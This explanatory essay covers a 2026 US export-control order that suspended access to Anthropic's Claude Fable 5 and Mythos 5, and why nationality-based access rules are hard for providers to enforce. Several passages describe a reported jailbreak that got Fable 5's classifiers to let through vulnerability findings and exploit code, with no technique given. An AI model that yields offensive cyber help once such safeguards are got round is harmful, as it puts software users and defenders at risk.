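# Restricting AI models by nationality or user class: why providers' access controls may be too coarse for the rule

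## What happened when the United States barred foreign nationals from two AI models?

Governments and AI companies sometimes want to limit who can use an AI model, for example by nationality, country, employer or intended use. The company that runs the model has to apply the rule, whoever writes it, and can do so only with the information it has about its users.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, and the general public had no access to them for more than two weeks. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) counted this as the first time the United States had enforced export controls to limit access to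 an AI model. Until then, those controls had affected AI almost entirely through chip sales.

### How people reach a hosted model

A model like Claude consists of billions of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Some developers publish their weights, after which they have no practical way to recall the copies.

Anthropic offers Claude as a hosted model rather than publishing its weights. Users send requests over the internet to servers run by Anthropic or a cloud company, and the servers compute the answers and send them back. As Rozenshtein points out, the weights of a hosted model never leave the servers. The provider can therefore cut off every user at any moment, whereas a publisher of weights cannot cut off people who already have them. Fable 5 could be withdrawn worldwide in an evening only because it was hosted.

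The most familiar way to use Claude is through a chat account at Claude.ai or one of Anthropic's work tools, such as Claude Code. Software developers more often use the application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to the model and receive answers. Cloud companies also resell the model, so a firm that already rents computers from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft can call Claude from there. Other firms build products on top of the model, from customer-service assistants to internal search tools. People who use those products may have no account with Anthropic and may not know that they are using Claude.

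A restriction on people has to cover every route by which they can reach the model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to look beyond direct logins to internal tools, autonomous agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves) and any other system that passes text or code to a restricted model. If a foreign employee or contractor can trigger such a system, even indirectly, the company may have an export problem. For example, if a Brazilian accountant on a work visa in Chicago asks her employer's expenses software a question and the software calls Fable 5, she is a foreign user of Fable 5, even though Anthropic has no record of her.

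### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to a closed group in April 2026, and had warned about the model's hacking abilities. On 9 June it launched two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Fable 5 was the first model of that power available to ordinary customers. Mythos 5 went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

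The two share the same underlying model but, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), have different safeguards. Some safeguards come from training, which makes the model tend to decline dangerous requests. Others are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block those that look like harmful security work. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to err heavily towards blocking, so they also stopped many requests that were probably harmless, and users complained. The company also kept customer data for 30 days so that it could check for past misuse.

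A layer of checks therefore separated the general public from Mythos 5, and a way around such checks is called a jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak gets the model to do one particular thing the checks should have stopped, which may be nearly harmless. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole range of dangerous abilities, and one that worked on Fable 5 would have come close to giving users access to Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually.

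The US government knew about the model before its public release. Anthropic says that it worked with US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute (a government testing body) and several private organisations to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026), but this claim comes from one unnamed source on one side of the dispute. The law did not require formal approval. An executive order of 2 June had asked federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show models to the government up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026).

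### Eighteen days in June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arrived on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, at 5:21 pm Eastern time by Anthropic's account. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before it exported or transferred either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting. US export rules broadly define a foreign person as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or an organisation not set up under US law. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

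The order was an "is-informed" letter, which lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public rulemaking. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply, according to the Miami Herald. It is less clear how long Anthropic had to comply. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts it at roughly 90 minutes but gives no source. Anthropic says only that the order took effect immediately.

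By late that evening, Anthropic had begun to disable both models for all customers. Amazon Web Services confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why*. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, but National Law Review warned that service could be interrupted at firms that had already built Fable 5 into their systems. Some software also switches to the latest model automatically.

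On Saturday 13 June David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, published the administration's account of events. On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On Monday senior technical staff from Anthropic went to the Commerce Department in Washington for talks. Axios' *Scoop*, the first report of Lutnick's letter, had cited an unnamed official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

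Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June. In a second letter, which Axios saw (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the list at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. For four days, some foreign nationals could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while no customer could use Fable 5, which Anthropic had built for the general public.

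On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July and promised to restore it on cloud resellers' platforms as quickly as it could. By then it had trained a new safety classifier against the reported bypass. According to Spencer Fane's account of Lutnick's 30 June letter, Anthropic had also committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that similar actions could follow, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

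### Why Commerce acted: two accounts

Both parties trace the order to a jailbreak. According to Anthropic, it was reported by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic does not say how the report reached the government. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken concerns about the models to the White House. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, would neither confirm nor deny this.

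Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. On 12 June it described the flaws as few, minor and previously known. It later reported that, in its tests, less capable models could find the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reported that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic complied with the order but argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything, because none can rule out such jailbreaks.

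The administration's account comes mainly from Sacks, who now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Sacks, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner that both sides trusted had bypassed the guardrails that separate the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the fault or take the model down, Amodei declined, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the control. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Sacks's account is second-hand, since he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

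The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Anthropic probably did refuse to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked. It did not deny the request in either of its posts, and the official who spoke to Axios also described a failed attempt to get the company to pause. Bove, citing Politico, lists requests to pull the model voluntarily among the demands that Amodei had resisted. Anthropic thought the request was unreasonable and publicly explained why it considered a recall unjustified.

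Nearly all the public technical evidence on the severity of the bypass comes from Anthropic. The evidence is specific, with named models and a result for each, and the experts who signed the open letter sided with the company. But Anthropic had a stake in the matter because its product was off the market. Its account also became less reassuring over time, as the 30 June post mentioned exploit code that the 12 June statement had not.

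The government has offered much less. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the July hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's own testing body, as the group that does such evaluations. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This does not settle the point, because strong safeguards can still have a hole, but it is hard to reconcile with talk of a cyber weapon. Unless the government publishes its own findings, Anthropic has the stronger argument about severity.

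Other motives may have played a part. A source told Semafor, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when discussing the Fable jailbreak with the company. Anthropic was also in an open feud with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to those earlier disputes.

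### An order about foreigners

A jailbreak works equally well for anyone who knows it, regardless of nationality. The order singled out foreigners for two reasons. According to the Miami Herald, Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Export controls are also meant to keep things from foreign recipients.

Under the order, US citizens in the United States could keep using Fable 5 without a licence. But they lost access that same Friday, along with everyone else, because Anthropic had, in its own words, "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The company said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Its explanation raises the questions of why its systems could not distinguish the people the order covered from everyone else, and whether cutting off all users was the only way to comply.

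## Whom did the order cover, and is using a hosted model an export?

To comply with the June order without shutting everyone out, Anthropic would have had to decide whether each person who sent a request needed a licence. The terms of that test come from the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. The regulations define a "foreign person" fairly precisely, but it is far less certain that asking a hosted model a question is an "export". If it isn't, Commerce may have had no power to issue most of the order.

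### Who counts as a foreign person

Section 772.1 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual", which includes refugees and people with asylum. The definition also covers foreign governments, international organisations, and companies that are neither incorporated nor organised to do business in the United States. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the regulations, uses the same definition for individuals, so the Commerce Department could not easily widen the category by changing its own rules.

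The order did not cover green-card holders, because they are lawful permanent residents. The regulations treat "foreign national" and "foreign person" as synonyms, and neither term includes them. In everyday speech, though, an Indian citizen with a green card is a foreign national, so Anthropic's description of the order as a ban on "foreign nationals" is easy to misread as covering her.

People on temporary visas are foreign persons, however long they have lived in the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, a guidance document from before 2013, lists tourists, students, businesspeople, researchers, airline staff and diplomats among those the rules cover. A student with a valid visa lives in the United States lawfully but is still a foreign person, so *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, is imprecise when it describes foreign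 persons as people who are not "lawful residents or citizens".

Taken literally, the order also covered Americans using Fable 5 abroad, such as from a hotel in Paris, although Anthropic described it as applying only to foreign nationals. The order required a licence for exports to any destination worldwide, as well as for exports to foreign persons. Section 734.13, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, counts any shipment or transmission of an item out of the country as an export, whoever receives it.

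The table applies the letter's wording to some typical users, assuming for now that using the model counts as an export.

| User | Foreign person? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No | No |
| Indian citizen with a green card in Ohio | No | No |
| Refugee in Texas with protected status | No | No |
| Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco | Yes | Yes |
| French tourist in New York | Yes | Yes |
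| Canadian developer in Toronto, employed by a US company | Yes | Yes |
| US citizen in Paris | No | Yes, on a literal reading |

Anthropic therefore needed to know where each user was and, for users in the United States, their citizenship or immigration status. Knowing the customer's company was not enough. A firm incorporated in Delaware is not a foreign person, but it may employ one, such as a Brazilian accountant on a work visa in its Chicago office.

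### Deemed exports: why location is not enough

When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, export law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export.

An Indian engineer in San Francisco may have an American internet address, phone number, bank card and employer. If a company released controlled technology to her at her desk, the law would still treat this as an export to India. A filter that blocked every connection from outside the United States would not block her.

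The idea makes sense in the workplace. In its FAQs, the Bureau of Industry and Security argues that the most effective way to disclose sensitive know-how is to work side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor. A visiting engineer can take home what she has learned even if no one ships any goods.

Normally, an employer needs a licence only if the technology is controlled and sending it to the employee's home country would require one. The home country is usually the one where the employee most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom counts as British for this purpose, even while visiting the United States. If the home country is unclear, the Bureau looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

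The June order made the question simpler because it required a licence for every country. Anthropic needed to know only whether a user was a foreign person, not whether she was British or Chinese. But the deemed-export system still depends on the exporter being able to find this out. According to the FAQs, this information usually comes from CVs and company background checks, and some licence applicants must submit a plan that covers staff screening, training and security. A chip laboratory can do this for each engineer it hires, but Anthropic would have had to do it for a public service with hundreds of millions of users.

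### The letter and its two legal grounds

Commerce had used is-informed letters before, but more narrowly. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has fairly regularly sent them to US exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, requiring licences for dealings with particular parties that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. Commerce does not publish the letters, which often come before broader public restrictions. Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

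Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of the two models, "including deemed export or deemed re-export". A deemed re-export happens abroad, for example when someone in Germany releases controlled US technology to a person from a third country. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times, but it cited legal authority. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two grounds.

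One was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act. It lets Commerce control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The text on LegalFix expressly allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export needs a licence, so the statute supports the use of a letter.

The section gives weaker support to this particular letter. The power applies to technology that the government has identified under subsection (a), which requires a regular process involving several departments (GovInfo) and a period for public notice and comment (Justia). Lutnick's letter arrived three days after Anthropic launched the models, too soon for public consultation on them. Commerce could reply that it had already identified some broader class of AI technology, but neither Mayer Brown nor the Harvard Law Review essay mentions one.

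The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which concerns foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets officials tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. These countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few heavily restricted ones such as Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU.

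This ground is much narrower than the order. The rule concerns the military intelligence services of about ten countries, but the order required a licence for every foreign person worldwide, so a Canadian nurse needed one on the same terms as a GRU officer. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide requirement.

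One defence of the wider order is that the rule also covers diversion, in which an item goes to an innocent-looking recipient and ends up with a forbidden one. A GRU officer might use Claude through a front company in Lisbon or a contractor in Dubai, and a control limited to Russia would miss both. However, the same reasoning would justify requiring a licence for Americans, whom foreign agencies can also recruit. It is also hard to describe every use by every foreigner as one of the "specific exports" the rule refers to.

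The choice of section 744.22 as the legal basis also affected licensing. The Bureau reviews licence applications under that section with a presumption of denial, which is sensible for a sale to Chinese military intelligence. Anthropic would have to overcome the same presumption to get a licence for the Canadian nurse, although the reasons for it have nothing to do with her.

### What does a user of a hosted model receive?

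Whatever the grounds, Commerce could require a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer. Serving a user abroad counts as an export only if something the regulations control leaves the United States, and serving a foreign person inside the country counts only if someone releases controlled technology or source code to them.

Critics point out that a person in Berlin who asks Fable 5 to repair a spreadsheet formula sends and receives only text, while the model's weights, source code and design stay on the server. Mayer Brown describes the order as novel both because Commerce treated an AI model itself as a controlled item and because it treated access to the model as an export. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

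The regulations also define "release" narrowly. Under section 734.15, technology is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when someone shares it orally or in writing. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has yet been revealed. Fable 5's users could not see how the model worked even if they tried. The essay concludes that without a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States.

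The argument does not cover Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights. The essay accepts that giving them access probably is a release of technology. Rozenshtein also thinks export controls fit weights most cleanly, but he warns that controlling them could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government. The order therefore had a firmer legal basis for restricting a small group of foreign engineers at Anthropic than for restricting the general public.

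#### Three advisory opinions on cloud computing

The critics' best evidence is how Commerce has treated cloud services. In 2008 a company asked whether firms that rent out computing power over the internet were exporters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that the regulations did not cover the service because the provider does not ship or transmit commodities, software or technology to the user. The answer would change if the provider also sent the user controlled software or non-public technical manuals.

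The company also asked about nationality, and the Bureau replied that the provider "is not required to inquire about the nationality of the customer". A separate rule forbids Americans from knowingly assisting certain missile, chemical and biological weapons work, whether through exports or services. Even under that rule, the Bureau told the company to consider the user's location if it knew of certain missile activities, but did not require it to ask about nationality.

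Another part of the opinion had already dealt with a difficulty like Anthropic's. Some computers exported under a special exemption came with a ban on access by nationals of five countries, including Iran and Cuba. The Bureau decided that the ban did not apply to cloud services that pool many machines, calling it "impractical" where nobody can tell which machine a given user is on. The obstacle was identifying the machine rather than the person, but the Bureau accepted that an access rule written for one kind of system may not work on another.

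The second opinion, from 2011, dealt with foreign IT administrators who maintain a cloud provider's systems. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), it concluded that the provider makes no deemed export when those administrators might see customers' data.

The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is closest to the case of a hosted model. It concerns an online store where customers run software on the seller's servers without downloading it. The Bureau found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. That is also a fair description of a chat with Claude. DeButts (2014) wrote that the three opinions together gave a complete account of how software companies could serve customers abroad without export authorisation. According to Mayer Brown, companies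 have relied widely on the opinions, which are still on the Bureau's website.

The opinions are less reliable than this history suggests. The Bureau warned in its 2009 letter that different facts may produce different obligations. The provider in that case rented out raw computing power and could not see what its customers ran, whereas Anthropic supplies the capability itself and uses classifiers to check requests. Section 734.3(d) of the regulations also prevents companies from relying on advisory opinions as decisions about which items are subject to the rules. In the 2014 opinion, the Bureau ruled out an export of software but added that "there may be export of technology in this context", without explaining when.

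Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. They argue that the bill would be odd if Commerce already had that power. This is some evidence that Commerce lacks it, but legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already hold.

Anthropic may have another argument, because the regulations exempt published software. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this plausible, since Anthropic had released Fable 5 so widely. However, the argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the critics' case. Anthropic gave the public wide use of the model but kept the software to itself, so it would struggle to argue both that users never received the software and that it had published the software to them.

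### Could the answers themselves be exports?

Rozenshtein offers the most promising theory for the government, which is based on the model's answers rather than the model itself. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 gives a user instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, the answer could itself be controlled technology. This theory avoids the question of whether the user received the model, because the user plainly received the answer. It also fits the gap in the 2014 opinion.

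The existing regulations offer some basis for such an argument. They define "intrusion software" as software designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections in order to extract data or run outside instructions. Working exploit code for a well-defended system might meet that definition, and instructions for making it might count as technology if the regulations control the item concerned.

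But this theory justifies controlling only certain answers. The regulations do not cover published information or information outside their definition of technology. A birthday poem, a repaired spreadsheet formula and an explanation of a well-known software flaw would all fall outside them. Lutnick's letter did not distinguish between answers or, according to Mayer Brown, identify the controlled items that the models could help someone make. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the dangerous answer does not yet exist when a user opens an account, so the government is again restricting potential access.

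The government could also argue that providing a model's answers amounts to handing over the technology if the answers let a rival rebuild the model's abilities. A rival could do this through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train its own model. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting Claude's abilities this way.

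The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run. With much effort, an expert can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from the object code. Yet section 734.13 expressly excludes object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every model answer one.

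The comparison is limited because the exclusion applies only inside the United States, and sending controlled object code abroad is still an export. Copying a model by distillation may also be more practical than recovering source code by reverse engineering. Even so, the theory fits a laboratory running an organised campaign of queries far better than a person asking for help with a letter, because a handful of answers does not contain enough information to rebuild a model.

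Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* criticised the 2014 advisory opinion as too literal. A foreigner who runs Adobe Photoshop on an American server can use it as if it were installed at home, apart from a slight lag. The point is stronger for an AI model with hacking abilities, because an attacker wants working exploits and has little reason to care where the weights are.

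This is a good reason for governments to care about access, but it does not make access an export under the present definitions, which depend on what someone sends or reveals. Remote use is also not quite the same as having a copy, because Anthropic can still watch for misuse and close the account.

Finally, the government could defend the blanket ban as a precaution. If nobody can predict which conversation will produce a dangerous answer, it may be safer to require a license for all of them. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would need such an argument, and that it would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked. If they reliably stopped dangerous answers, there would be little left to guard against. The government has published far less evidence about the safeguards than Anthropic has. Even a grave risk would not answer the legal objection, because the government would still need a statute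 that permits the precaution.

The argument about answers is the strongest of these for the government, but it supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. For ordinary use of Fable 5, the critics have the better reading of the regulations. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce may have wanted to deal with the models' offensive outputs without asserting power over AI models in general. That may well have been the motive, but the letter's wording covers the models as a whole.

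It is not clear that other laws would have served Commerce better. US sanctions law covers services as well as exports, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services. But the main sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", a term that could include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes.

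### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes AI tools for lawyers, took the question to court on 23 June, while both models were still under the order. It sued Lutnick and other defendants in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). TechSpot describes Legion as a San Jose startup, and The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reports that it is a US company with Canadian developers who work from Canada.

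Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had made it central to building and running its product, though the model had been available for only three days. It made the strong claim that the harm from losing the model was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because competitors could get ahead in ways it would never recover from.

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the main sanctions statute, as well as the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Its complaint also raised the argument about informational materials. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026) and to issue a preliminary injunction to stop the government from enforcing it in the meantime.

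Legion's Canadian developers were foreign persons outside the United States, so the order covered them directly. Any American employees in California could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 and lost access only because Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The government could have blamed Anthropic's decision for the harm to the American employees, but not for the harm to the Canadians. This gave Legion a firmer basis for suing than a customer with only American staff would have had.

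Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion filed. The June coverage reports no ruling, and it is unclear whether Legion dropped the suit or a judge dismissed it. The withdrawal left nothing for an injunction to stop, and federal courts generally do not rule on disputes that have ended. They sometimes make an exception when the government could easily repeat what it did, and Commerce had expressly kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

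## Why can a provider's access controls not apply a nationality rule?

Anthropic had to apply the June order on the evening it arrived, regardless of how a court would have ruled on it. The company had no record of each user's nationality and, for many requests, no way to tell which person had sent them. This missing information was a bigger obstacle than the software, since software for nationality rules is common and the US government published a guide to it in 2014.

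### How a system decides on a request

Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 to check some code. Her request reaches the provider's servers with a credential, such as a login session or an API key (a secret string that a program sends with every request). The servers first check that the credential is genuine and find the account it belongs to. This step, called authentication, shows that the sender holds a credential for the account, but not what her citizenship is or even whether she opened the account herself.

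The servers must then decide whether the account may use Fable 5, a step called authorisation. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) divides this work among several components. They wrote it for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order.

In this scheme, an information point looks up attributes, which are recorded facts such as the user's job or employer. A decision point compares those facts with the policy and decides whether to permit the request. An enforcement point then allows or refuses the request. For a hosted model, the enforcement point might be a server between the internet and the model that returns an error to anyone not permitted to use the model.

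Attributes can describe the thing the user wants, such as the name of the model, as well as the user herself. The system can also test conditions of the moment, such as the time or her location. The June order needed all of this, because on a literal reading even an American in Paris required a licence. With "US person" as shorthand for anyone who is not a foreign person, the policy would be:

`allow if the model is unrestricted, or if the user is a US person and is in the United States`

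A programmer could write the code for a nationality rule in a few minutes. The code would use the accounts, permissions and settings in the control plane, the part of an online service that determines who may use what.

### Roles and attributes

Most business software controls access by role. An administrator gives each member of staff a role, such as manager or analyst, that carries a set of permissions. On OpenAI's developer platform, for example, roles bundle permissions such as sending requests to models or uploading files, and a user with several roles has all the permissions those roles include.

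Attribute-based control is more flexible because, when a request arrives, the system tests whatever facts the policy mentions. Hu and colleagues treat role-based control as a special case in which the only attribute is the role. An administrator could therefore apply a simple nationality rule with roles alone, by creating a "US person" role and assigning it to the people who qualify.

Roles work less well when a rule combines several facts. An American who may use Fable 5 in Ohio but not in Paris would need one role at home and another abroad, and someone would have to switch her role every time she travelled. If the rule also varied by model or by type of work, the roles would multiply, a problem that the 2014 guide calls "role explosion".

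Cloud companies already sell the more flexible kind of access control. Customers can rent AI models, including Claude, through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock works with IAM*, they can write policies that test tags, which are labels attached to users and resources. One AWS example, for its file-storage service, refuses everyone except users tagged as product managers. AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* includes a policy that blocks one named model, which a customer can apply to its whole organisation. Combining the two policies, with "US person" in place of the job title, would implement most of the June order.

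The model companies' own settings are coarser. OpenAI lets customers list models to allow or deny, but each list applies to a project (a workspace for keys and files) rather than to a person, according to OpenAI's *Model, tool, and data controls with Terraform*. A customer could still create a project and admit only US persons. Anthropic's settings fit the rule more closely. According to its *Manage model access for your organization*, enterprise customers can switch most Claude models on or off for everyone or for a particular custom role, but the Haiku models always stay available to every member.

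So control planes can express a nationality rule, though some need a workaround. A consumer chat service has no company administrator to set one up, but the provider writes the service's software and could add a nationality check itself.

### What the rule needs besides a line of code

A provider can enforce a nationality rule only if it can write the rule as a policy, knows the nationality of the person actually using the model, and has an enforcement point that can block that person from using that model. A system can meet any one of these conditions and fail the others.

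The need for data is easy to overlook in the 2014 guide by Hu and colleagues. They say that attribute-based policies are limited only by the computer language and the richness of the available attributes, and they list "US Person status, nationality, and security clearance" as possible attributes for the users of a file system. However, that file system belongs to a workplace, where an administrator sets up each user and an authority within the organisation keeps the details current. Hu and colleagues also assume that somebody has already tied each user to a trusted identity. A public chat service cannot assume this about a stranger who signed up with an email address.

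The system's data about each user must also be correct. Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019), in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems*, point out that a system with a wrong value for someone will give that person the wrong access, whether the error came from carelessness, delay or malice. They add that people should not be able to alter their own clearance. A checkbox marked "I am a US citizen" would not meet that requirement if someone could gain access to the model by ticking it falsely.

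Anthropic explained the shutdown by saying it could not reliably verify nationality "in real-time". The rule does not strictly need real-time verification of nationality, because citizenship rarely changes and, as the 2014 guide notes, a system can look up attributes in advance and store them. A provider could check each user's nationality once and consult the record afterwards, although it would have to keep checking location. But the order took effect immediately, so Anthropic would have needed those records already.

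Without those records, the wording of the policy determines who gets access. "Allow if the user is a US person" and "refuse if the user is a foreign person" have the same effect when the provider knows every user's status. When it knows no one's status, the first policy refuses everyone and the second refuses no one. Anthropic's shutdown had the same result as applying the first policy with no nationality data. The letter threatened penalties for letting foreign users in but not for keeping Americans out, so a cautious company would have reason to choose the first policy.

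Enforcement can fail even when the data is good. Anthropic does not yet apply its enterprise model settings to Claude in Chrome, which works inside a web browser, or to Claude Security. Older versions of Claude Code still show members the models that their employer has disabled, but requests for those models fail. Blocking the requests matters more than hiding the models, because a user can tamper with software on her own computer but not with a check on the provider's servers. OpenAI tells customers to allow up to 30 minutes for a change of role to take effect, which is harmless in ordinary office use but awkward if a government order applies immediately.

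### Six routes to the same model

How much a provider knows about a person depends on how that person reaches the model. The table shows what the provider usually knows for each of six routes, though individual customers differ.

| Route | What the provider can usually see | Who is likely to know the person's nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | Email address, plan, internet address, and billing details if the user pays | Nobody except the user |
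| Enterprise seat | Named account, employer and role | The employer |
| Provider's own staff | Personnel file and work account | The provider |
| Shared API key | Organisation, workspace and key | The customer, if it tracks who uses the key |
| App built on the API | The app maker's organisation and key | The app maker's business customers, or nobody |
| Cloud reseller | The cloud customer's company details | The cloud customer |

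#### People with their own accounts

A provider can link a consumer account to a person fairly well, but it doesn't know that person's nationality. An Indian engineer's account in San Francisco may look just like her American neighbour's, and no employer is involved who could tell the provider which is which. The link to a person is also imperfect, because couples and flatmates share logins.

An enterprise seat is an account that an employer gives to a named employee. The employer often knows whether that employee is a foreign person, especially if it handles controlled technology and must screen its staff. Anthropic says enterprise customers can automatically copy staff groups from their own directory, so a personnel department could keep a group of US persons there, and an administrator could give that group a role that includes Fable 5.

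The administrator would have to move each foreign colleague out of the standard User, Admin and Owner roles, because Anthropic applies limits by role only to staff on custom roles. Anyone with a standard role can use every model that the organisation has enabled. Permissions also add up, so the foreign-staff role cannot take away access that another role grants. If a French engineer is in both the foreign-staff group and the security researchers' group, and the researchers' role includes Fable 5, she can use it.

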